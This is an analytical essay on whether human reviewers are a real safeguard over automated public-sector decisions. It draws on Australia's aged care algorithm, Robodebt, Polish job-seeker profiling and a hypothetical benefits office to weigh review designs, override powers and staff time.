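Any plan to combine people and software needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. In the second stage of Green's proposal, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

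Part of Green's argument applies less well to benefits. Most of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer tries to predict better than a statistical model. A benefits reviewer can ask a claimant whether the money in her account is hers, and so learn a fact the software never had. Green's argument gives no reason to think people are worse than software at this, although they may not think to ask.

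The proposal also relies on human judgment. A council could approve a system after reading a favourable report as uncritically as an official signs a file, and Green concedes that getting the public to take part effectively is still an open problem. Despite these objections, an agency that offers human review as a safeguard should have to show that it works, which few laws now require.

### Reviewers who absorb the blame

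Green's point about blame builds on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. American news coverage focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the fact that Airbus already knew of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

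Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

A fault in a benefits system resembles the Therac-25 more than a plane crash, because it usually emerges slowly from many cases. The press may therefore not blame individual reviewers, but the agency still can, because their names are on the files. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, so the article does not establish who should pay or lose their job. But it suggests a check that an agency can make in advance by comparing what reviewers will be held responsible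 for with what they can see and change. The senior official who approved the system should be responsible for the rest.

### The case for automating more

Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. Opponents of such a right point to problems with how people decide now. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace errors and prejudice in public administration to the limits of human thinking and group decision-making. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees AI as a possible remedy for inconsistent use of discretion among low-level officials, but fears that its opacity threatens the core values of administrative law. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that some people wait years for an agency's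 ruling, and doubts that they would all insist on a human one.

A preference for human judgment can lead to worse decisions. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that was good at predicting which water pipes were defective. The people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq mainly argues that adding a person to a good system can increase errors. The US federal sentencing guidelines were a simple set of fixed rules, and in 2005 the Supreme Court let judges depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites research in which probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

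In the hypothetical benefits office, this can happen because the system is wrong in only 5% of cases, which leaves 19 right outcomes for every wrong one. If staff reviewed every case, errors would fall only if the share of wrong outcomes they corrected was more than 19 times the share of right outcomes they made wrong. Reviewers who corrected 25% of the wrong outcomes would add more errors than they removed if they also changed more than about 1.3% of the right ones. This counts every error equally, but many people would think it worse to refuse someone who is entitled to support than to pay someone who is not.

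Huq questions whether dealing with a person is more dignified than dealing with a machine. A claimant who goes before a rushed official has to reveal her problems to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. Some people would probably rather deal with a machine, but they may still want a way to reach a person afterwards.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", supported by testing and audits, instead of a right to a human decision. On this view, someone like Taylor should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her, because every system makes some errors. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where the standard of proof tolerates some wrongful convictions. But courts also let convicted people appeal. Later improvements to an automated system do little to help someone who cannot pay her rent this month.

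Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to oversight of the system. Huq's evidence also comes mostly from predictions, so it has little bearing on fixed-rule software, whose accuracy depends on whether someone coded the law correctly and whether the records are right.

Supporters and critics of automation are closer than they first appear. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expect machine learning to make government more accurate, less prejudiced and more efficient, but still want officials to have ways to engage with the public empathically. Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to support their case with evidence and to weigh human failures against those of machines. An agency can make this comparison separately for each kind of decision.

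### Four ways to arrange review

Suppose that 2,400 of the hypothetical office's 6,000 wrong outcomes are refusals and 3,600 are awards.

**Review of every case** gives reviewers a chance to catch any error. But the office only has enough hours to spend 15 minutes on each application, and a full review takes 40. Nevada has planned an even faster version for unemployment claims. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a generative AI tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, and a human referee would review each recommendation. Nevada aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, which would leave hardly any time to check the transcript. If a referee disagreed with the tool, the department would investigate. This would help it find faults in the tool, but a busy referee might agree just to avoid an investigation.

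**Review of adverse outcomes** concentrates on people who stand to lose something. The office has enough staff time to review all its refusals in full, which takes 24,000 hours. These reviews cannot reveal any of the 3,600 wrong awards, some of which claimants will later have to repay. Huq adds that this skews the remaining errors, since a reviewer who sees only refusals can make mistakes only in the claimant's favour. An agency may accept this if it considers wrongful refusals the more serious error, but it should choose it knowingly and budget for it.

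**Review on request** takes much less staff time. If one in ten refused applicants asks, the office has 3,600 reviews to do, which take 2,400 hours. Applicants can also provide information that isn't in the file. But wrong refusals go unreviewed when the applicant doesn't ask. If wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than anyone else, only 240 of the 2,400 will do so. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who asks. Green objects that the procedure places the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means and knowledge to use it.

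**Oversight of the system as a whole** means testing it before use, auditing it, checking random samples of its outcomes and fixing the causes of errors, which can correct thousands of cases at once. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions because an agency can reuse one evaluation for many decisions.

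Random samples reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose the office checks 2,000 random cases a year. A fault that affects 600 applicants will appear about ten times in the sample, often enough for someone to notice a pattern. A fault that affects 60 will appear about once, if at all, and will look like an isolated error. Complaints from those 60 people are more likely to expose it. But people are unlikely to complain about an award they should not have received, so the office needs samples to find those errors. Combining system oversight with review on request is therefore useful in practice, and there is also a legal reason for it, since spot checks alone do not meet the ICO's test.

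### Choosing for the benefits office

Green's scheme covers discretion directly and stakes indirectly, through the standard of trustworthiness. It does not cover reversibility or the share of unusual cases, both of which affect when a reviewer should see a case.

*Stakes* are how much a wrong outcome would harm the person. *Reversibility* is whether a later correction would make up for that harm. If the stakes are high and the harm is hard to undo, review has to come before the decision takes effect, because review on request would come too late. *Discretion* determines whether a person must make the decision rather than check it. The *share of unusual cases* determines how many cases a reviewer has to open to find one that the software has handled wrongly. If unusual cases are rare but recognisable, the software can send only those to a reviewer.

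The table applies these criteria to four kinds of decision. It adds hardship payments to the example. Each year 3,000 of the people refused ask for a hardship payment, which the law lets staff grant "where fairness requires". Each request takes two hours.

| Decision | Cases a year | Stakes and reversibility | Discretion | Unusual cases | Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award when all records agree | 84,000 | A wrong award may become a debt; easy to correct if found early | None | Few | System oversight, with a random sample of 6,000 | 4,000 |
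| Refusal for missing documents | 12,000 | High, but easy to reverse if the office reopens and backdates the claim | Little | Some | Review on request (one in ten asks) | 800 |
| Refusal for savings above the limit | 24,000 | High; arrears may arrive after rent is overdue | Little | Many, such as joint accounts | Review of every refusal before it takes effect | 16,000 |
| Hardship payment | 3,000 | High and hard to reverse | Great | Most | Staff decide every case; software only collects the documents | 6,000 |

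This adds up to 26,800 hours and leaves 3,200 for finding and fixing the causes of errors. Reviewing every application for 15 minutes would have used all 30,000 hours without giving any application a full review.

Small changes in the facts would move a decision to another row. Refusals for missing documents are suitable for review on request only because the office reopens the claim when the papers arrive. If the law set a strict deadline, a claimant who was in hospital when the reminder came could permanently lose months of support, so a person should review the refusal before the office issues it. The office must also meet the legal conditions for automated decisions, which in the UK require a procedure for requesting review.

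The savings refusals take up more than half the hours, so the office should check whether reviewing them is worth the time. It could have reviewers examine a trial batch, then investigate the same cases thoroughly to see how many errors the reviewers corrected and how many they introduced. If nearly all the wrong refusals involved joint accounts, the software could send reviewers only the refusals with joint accounts. If reviewers missed most of the errors even with 40 minutes per case, the office would have to change the software, or what it tells the reviewers, before it could call their review a safeguard.

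## Giving reviewers the power to change the result

A 40-minute review of a savings refusal is worth the time only if the reviewer can turn the refusal into an award. Reviewers can lose that power even where the software has an override button. The law may bind them to the software's result, their managers may discourage overrides, or the screen may make disagreeing much more work than agreeing. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Removing a legal limit takes a new statute, which managers cannot pass, but a new statute will not stop supervisors from criticising overrides.

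### How Australian aged care assessors lost their override

Older Australians who need help to stay at home first see an assessor. Until 1 November 2025, the assessor used clinical judgment to choose one of four funding levels, as Kathy Eagar and Paul Sadler describe in Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. A new Aged Care Act and a new programme, Support at Home, then took effect. Assessors now enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and its algorithm picks one of eight levels.

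The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based. It uses what the person can do, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of similar people. In an internal email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, an official explains that the compounding factors are regression equations, which the Aged Care Rules do not specify. The IAT therefore applies a fixed formula, but part of it is statistical, and the Rules alone are not enough to work out a person's level.

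Assessors could override the result in a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. A staff guide from May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust results, and the software had override buttons, according to HelloCare (2025). But officials told a Senate inquiry that the government chose to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a year before the guide, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. Assessors and providers say they heard about the change only a few days before it took effect, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

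The department published the new instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Staff could still override the IAT to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. According to the department's talking points for the same day, the Rules do not allow any level other than the one the IAT produces. A prepared answer to whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people was "No", although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

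A second staff member, the assessment delegate, signs every classification and is the legal decision-maker. At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of this person was. An official replied that the delegate provides a "check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. According to the department, the delegate decides that the answers describe the person accurately, and those answers determine the level.

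Checking the facts matters because an assessment can take up to three hours, about 24% of assessments take place by telephone, and a wrong answer can produce a wrong level. Delegates can also request a correction within 42 days if they find an error. But their authority covers only the facts. The level is in effect an automated decision based on facts that people have collected. If those facts are right, the delegate has to sign the level even when it is plainly too low.

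Assessors can also describe a person's circumstances in free text, but the algorithm does not use these notes. The department says they help assessors write a support plan, which explains how to use the funding once the IAT has set the amount. An assessor who disagrees with a level might change answers to raise it. This would be harder to detect than an open override and would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the formula.

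### The case for a binding formula

The department had a reason for removing the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Needs may differ between places, but a gap that wide suggests assessors' habits differed too.

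Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence because, as Eagar and Sadler note, the balance averaged about $14,000 across 293,000 people, and the old programme let people carry money forward without limit. Some were saving for a hospital stay, and others could not find a worker to hire. Eagar led the design of the classification that Australia uses to fund residential care, so this criticism is not an objection to formulas in general.

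The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the binding formula in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), broadcast on 2 July. Rae argued that the rules "have to be the same for everyone" and that this is also how the government cut waiting times. Waits for an assessment reached ten months at their worst, and the median is now under a month. But the government reorganised the whole assessment system at about the same time, so the shorter waits do not show how an override would affect waiting times. Rae has also said that returning the decisions to assessors would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waits. Eagar and Sadler call these figures unsubstantiated.

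The main disagreement is about what consistency means. The formula gives the same level to people with the same answers, whichever assessor they see, which improves on the old system. But if the form does not ask about something that matters, two people with different needs will get the same level. The department wants people with similar needs to receive similar support, and the formula achieves this only to the extent that its questions capture those needs.

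### What nobody has tested

To support the formula, the department cites data from 22,002 assessments made during a three-month pilot in 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to assess whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The pilot data also had gaps, because assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half.

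The department later revised the algorithm, drawing on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. HelloCare (2026) reports that the department's secretary confirmed to the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form before the launch. No outside expert had audited its actual results either, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Pocock suggested giving a set of cases to independent clinicians and comparing their judgments with the algorithm's. At least two clinicians should assess each person without seeing the level chosen by the IAT or by each other. The department's argument becomes stronger if the clinicians differ from each other as much as they differ from the algorithm, but if they mostly agree with each other and the algorithm is the outlier, the algorithm has a fault.

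Requests for review are a poor substitute for such a test. Rae said that only half a percent of the 260,000 people assessed between September and March had sought a review, which would be about 1,300. But people have just 28 days to ask, and many may not know what level they should have received.

The outcomes of these reviews are also hard to interpret. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the department had registered about 800 requests under the new Act. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%). Aged Care Guide later reported that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions, changed or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing, while applicants had withdrawn another 215. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside the decision in 24% of all these cases, or 59% if the withdrawn requests and those without legal standing are excluded. Neither figure is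 an error rate for the algorithm, because the people who request reviews are not typical, and an assessor may have entered the wrong answers. A reviewer bound by the same Rules could correct a wrong answer, but could not raise a level that is too low for someone whose answers are all correct.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the January 2027 route

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes a report on the IAT published on 26 October 2026 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful debt-recovery scheme. One was for a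 route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

The department defended the IAT by pointing to its trials, but the Ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman's report is good evidence that staff cannot correct a bad result, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or estimate how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman's main recommendation, which does not depend on the error rate, is that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

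A month later, a Senate committee's interim report similarly recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wants the law changed immediately and blames flawed scoring for delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil Science also points out that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

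The Senate had already passed a bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston to restore the override around the beginning of July, with the governing Labor party opposed (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). To become law, a bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

The government has promised something narrower. Under the plan Rae outlined in July, a delegate who accepts the answers but thinks the level does not meet the person's needs could refer the case to the secretary of the department, who would have discretion to change the result. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the IAT sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

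This route would restore some authority, but to an official who has not met the person. Rae expects to need it for very few cases. The interviewer, Melissa Clarke, objected that nobody could know this before the grounds for referral were decided, and Rae called that a fair point. At the rate of 260,000 assessments in six months, referring 1% of cases would mean 100 a week. The secretary could not read them all, so other officials would have to, and they would need their own time, information and grounds for decisions. Ordinary reviews already take up to 90 days. Without interim support, a person could get the correct answer too late to stay at home.

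The Ombudsman's proposal gives the power to the delegate, who can phone the assessor the same day. It is more vulnerable to the old inconsistency, because "best interests" is a broad standard and almost anyone might benefit from more care. A compromise would let delegates change a level on the clinical ground, by no more than one or two levels, and send other cases to the department.

Disability support may raise the same issue. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes how the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that generate a person's budget. Anyone scrutinising legislation for such a tool should check whether the wording binds staff to the tool's result. If staff must decide "in accordance with" a method, as in aged care, they are bound by its result, and training cannot give them the power to change it. If they must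 "have regard to" the result, they have to consider it but may depart from it.

### When managers discourage overrides

Polish employment advisers could override job seekers' profiles but rarely did. The profiling software was a fixed-rule system that added up points for a job seeker's answers, and people it placed in the third category could get very little help. Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that advisers changed only 0.58% of profiles. Advisers said they lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective.

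None of these explanations is that the profiles needed little correction, which makes it harder to believe that they were nearly always right. Fear of supervisors is also a problem that someone reading the law would not see.

Auditors can also look for this kind of pressure in performance appraisals, in emails about colleagues who override too often, and in targets that count a changed result as an error or a delay. They can ask reviewers anonymously which recent results they would have changed if nobody had been counting overrides. If staff can readily name such cases but have no overrides on file, the problem is probably management.

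Contracts can have a similar effect. The organisations that carry out Australia's aged care assessments share $1.5 billion in five-year contracts. The department told them it would monitor overrides regularly and use contract management to raise any that broke the new guidance, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach". It had a legitimate reason, since overrides that the Rules forbid would be unlawful. But an organisation that wants to keep its contract might also discourage lawful overrides, such as those for end-of-life care. To avoid this, the department could also check whether staff use the permitted overrides often enough.

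### When disagreeing takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which it describes as rules-based, to recommend which cases its staff should act on. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. An official had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, but could accept one without giving a reason, by clicking a button and confirming that other records were up to date.

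Privacy International feared that officials would approve whatever the tool recommended. The manuals do not show how often that happened, but officials would have an incentive to do so if rejecting a recommendation took longer than accepting it. If each rejection took five extra minutes, an official who rejected ten of 60 recommendations a day would need 50 minutes more than a colleague who accepted them all. Officials might therefore accept recommendations to save time, even if they did not trust the software.

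Australia's IAT also prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result. This is reasonable, since an unexplained override is impossible to check and may hide favouritism. But an unexplained acceptance is just as hard to check, and the assessor may have accepted the result without reviewing it.

Software can also leave out a power that staff are meant to have. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that a 2022 law gave Australian staff more discretion over cutting off job seekers' payments, but the agency failed to update its largely automated system to reflect the change. An auditor should therefore sit beside a reviewer and watch them try to change a result. Counting the clicks, screens and minutes each choice requires takes an afternoon and may reveal more than reading the manual.

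### Designing an override that staff can use

Most of these obstacles have practical remedies, although each has a cost.

**Equal justification.** Reviewers should give a short reason whether they accept or reject a result, so that neither choice is quicker. In the hypothetical benefits office, staff review 24,000 savings refusals a year. A two-minute note on each would take 800 hours, which could come from the 3,200 hours the office has left over for fixing errors. The note should mention a fact from the case, such as "statement shows she is the only account holder". If the software offers a ready-made sentence like "I have considered all the evidence", reviewers will soon click it without reading. If the office cannot spare two minutes per case, it could ask for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances and a random tenth of rejections.

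**Protection from reprisal.** The agency should say in writing that an honest, reasoned override of an automated decision is not misconduct, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Where contractors employ the reviewers, the contract has to contain the same promise. Staff still have to answer for bad faith, such as awarding benefits to friends. A manager who thinks an override was wrong should take it to a colleague with legal or clinical expertise, who judges the case on its merits. Appraisals should not penalize or reward staff for the number of overrides they make, because rewards would encourage needless ones.

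**Power to halt the system.** An override corrects only one case. Suppose the office connects to a new source of bank records that misreads joint accounts. The office issues about 460 refusals a week based on savings, and a reviewer who finds the fault can correct only the cases in their own queue. The office could let any reviewer place a two-day hold on refusals that show the same pattern while a named official decides whether to suspend that part of the software. A hold also delays the answer for people waiting for money, so the office needs a fallback, such as a provisional payment. In aged care, the office could keep the person's existing support in place.

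When the software has applied a rule correctly but the reviewer thinks the rule is wrong, the reviewer may have no right to override it. They should still be able to record the objection and get an answer by a fixed date from someone who can change the rule. Australian officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. Without that number, an agency cannot know whether its staff see a problem. Ten similar objections in a month would be a good reason to re-examine a rule, even if each reviewer regarded their own case as an exception.

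Where the law binds staff to the automated result, changing the law should come first, because a better screen and a more supportive manager will only make it easier for staff to record disagreement. An agency in that position should ask the legislature to let staff override the result. Until it gets that power, it should not describe a reviewer's signature as a human decision.

### What unlimited override would cost

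The department's worry about consistency is a reason to limit overrides. Suppose the law let each of the benefits office's 20 reviewers waive the savings limit whenever they thought it fair. Each reviewer handles 1,200 of the 24,000 savings refusals. Half of them waive the limit in 2% of cases, and the other half in 10%. They would grant 1,440 extra awards a year. At €6,000 each, these would cost €8.64 million, which the office might have to save elsewhere.

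An applicant's chance of an award would also be five times higher with a lenient reviewer than with a strict one, even if neither was careless or biased. She would not know which kind she had. Something similar happened when American judges gained the power to depart from the sentencing guidelines. Some of the extra awards would go to people the limit treats badly, but we can't tell from the figures how many. The strict reviewers may be missing hardship, or the lenient ones may be giving in to applicants who argue well.

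Limiting the grounds for an override makes reviewers' decisions more consistent. Reviewers should have full power to correct a fact, such as who owns the money in a joint account, because two reviewers with the same bank statement should reach the same answer. They also need the power to correct a decision when the software has applied a rule wrongly. To depart from a correctly applied rule, they should have to state a ground, such as serious hardship, and get a second opinion if the sum is large. Reviewers can meet each month to compare their decisions on the same few cases and discuss why they differ.

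When the same exception recurs, changing the rule is fairer than relying on overrides. In June 2026 the Australian government said it would amend the Aged Care Rules to give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. The change covers everyone with the diagnosis, whichever delegate decides their case. But the announcement came seven months after the programme began, and some people with motor neurone disease decline quickly. An override could have let a delegate help them in the first week.

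## Giving reviewers enough time

Reviewers who can change a result also need time to find out whether it is wrong. Giving them that time conflicts with the aim of saving staff time, which is often why agencies buy software. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing automated benefit systems in the US, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) note that agencies often adopt these systems to process large numbers of claims more efficiently, but that overseeing the systems still takes people, time and money.

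The conflict can begin in the business case. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office had 80 staff before it automated, each working 1,500 hours a year, and they spent an hour on each of its 120,000 applications. It then bought software and kept 20 of the staff as reviewers, which saved 60 posts. But fully reviewing every application would take 80,000 hours a year, the work of about 53 people, so the software would have saved only 27 posts. The office saved the other 33 by not reviewing most applications properly, though the people who approved the purchase may not have described it that way.

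Automation can also create work, because each extra letter the software sends can lead to phone calls, objections and corrections. The cases that still reach staff tend to be harder, because the software handles the simple ones. Estimates of the time needed per case that were made before automation may therefore be too low.

### What Robodebt did to checking

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules, not AI. It compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported to the Department of Human Services with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had made such comparisons for years. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, the ones with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient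 and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department did not try to recover money until this review was complete.

The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Staff would have needed 43 years to check them at the old rate. Instead, the department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

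Someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits in the second half. The software would average her income to $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she earned nothing, and treat her as overpaid. She would owe nothing, because the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people to the website. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) points out that this shifted the job of checking the calculations from staff to the people affected. Many could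 not do it because they no longer had payslips from up to five years earlier or their employer had closed. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

More staff time alone would not have fixed this, because averaged income could not legally prove a debt, however carefully an official checked the arithmetic. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not reply. In early 2017 the department added a manual step before the software could use averaging, but averaging featured in 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Under the old procedure, officers had used their time to obtain actual pay records.

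The labour savings did not last either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Renée Leon, who became head of the department in 2017, told the commission that the government did not want to hire more permanent public servants for this work. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, said the government had since created thousands of permanent jobs.

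### How targets discourage checking

Senior officials judged Robodebt by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to the royal commission's report (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Karen Harfield, a general manager in the department, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022).

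In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer on an external contract described a target of three finalised reviews a day, or 15 a week. Staff said that managers publicly shamed those who fell behind and that the pressure led staff to cut corners. The department denied that staff had to finalise a set number of reviews.

A target for finalised cases rewards an officer for accepting the figure she already has, because she cannot finalise a case while she is waiting for a former employer to find old payslips. This is true even at three reviews a day, which allows more than two hours for each.

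Targets can have the same effect in an office that reviews every case. If each reviewer in the hypothetical office must complete 6,000 applications a year, they have 15 minutes per application. If accepting a result takes 12 minutes and investigating it takes 40, a reviewer can investigate only about 11% of cases without falling behind. That is more than the 5% of outcomes that are wrong, but reviewers may not be able to tell in 12 minutes which ones those are. For example, a joint account may look like any other until somebody asks whose money is in it. A reviewer who doubts the results in 20% of cases must leave nearly half of them uninvestigated or miss the target.

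### What happened to staff who objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worried that the process did not give officers the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's document, she told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later her assistant director and director. In January 2017 she emailed the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell. Campbell assured staff that day that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The commission found that this assurance was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports. A taskforce later found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times, according to SBS.

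Another long-serving employee spoke to a journalist in January 2017. Within 15 minutes, the minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. A whistleblower had also complained that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence the recipient or employer had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect but also decided it needed a manual check. The commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

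Officers who reviewed debts after a complaint had similar difficulties. In InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023), review officer Luke Baker recalls that files no longer contained an explanation of the debt and that staff had no training in reviewing averaged decisions. According to Bannister in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, staff who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended.

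The commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence may not have been typical. Riotact (2023) reports that many of those who made submissions withheld their names for fear of repercussions, so others may have stayed silent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes, that managers review and respond to their feedback, and that senior executives spend some time in front-line jobs. An agency could apply this to workloads by asking reviewers how long a proper check takes before it decides how many reviewers it needs.

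### The argument that review is unaffordable

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

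Rojas also proposed giving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as few permissions and as small a role as possible. The department would monitor its networks continuously and follow "zero-trust" principles, under which a system checks every request for access, even from inside the network. Agents could run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between them and the outside world.

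Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. Phogat favours keeping humans in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, since whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences. This argument addresses responsibility but not where an agency would find the reviewers.

Both officials were talking mainly about IT and security, where Rojas's safeguards make sense because they limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do. The safeguards would not help the woman with the joint account. An agent permitted only to read bank records and issue refusals could wrongly refuse her without exceeding its permissions, and the network monitoring would show nothing unusual.

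The point about resources is harder to dismiss. If an agency has too few staff to review cases properly, appointing nominal reviewers only hides the shortage. But the shortage doesn't make it safe to automate everything staff used to check, and the agency could instead limit the software to decisions that don't need a reviewer. Will does not say how many staff the department had lost or how many cases each remaining person handled, so it is hard to judge whether review had become impossible or just a lower priority. An agency that uses this argument should publish both numbers.

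### What 30,000 hours can pay for

The hypothetical office can work out how many cases its staff have time to review before it promises anyone a review. The table excludes the hardship requests, which staff decide themselves.

| What staff review | Time per case | Hours | Reviewers needed | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120,000 applications | 40 minutes | 80,000 | About 53 | None (50,000 short) |
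| All 120,000 applications | 15 minutes | 30,000 | 20 | None |
| All 36,000 refusals | 40 minutes | 24,000 | 16 | 6,000 |
| Only the 24,000 savings refusals | 40 minutes | 16,000 | About 11 | 14,000 |

If the office reviews every refusal in full, it could use half of the remaining 6,000 hours to check a random sample of awards. The other half would give each reviewer 75 hours a year for training and 75 for deciding cases without the software, to stay in practice.

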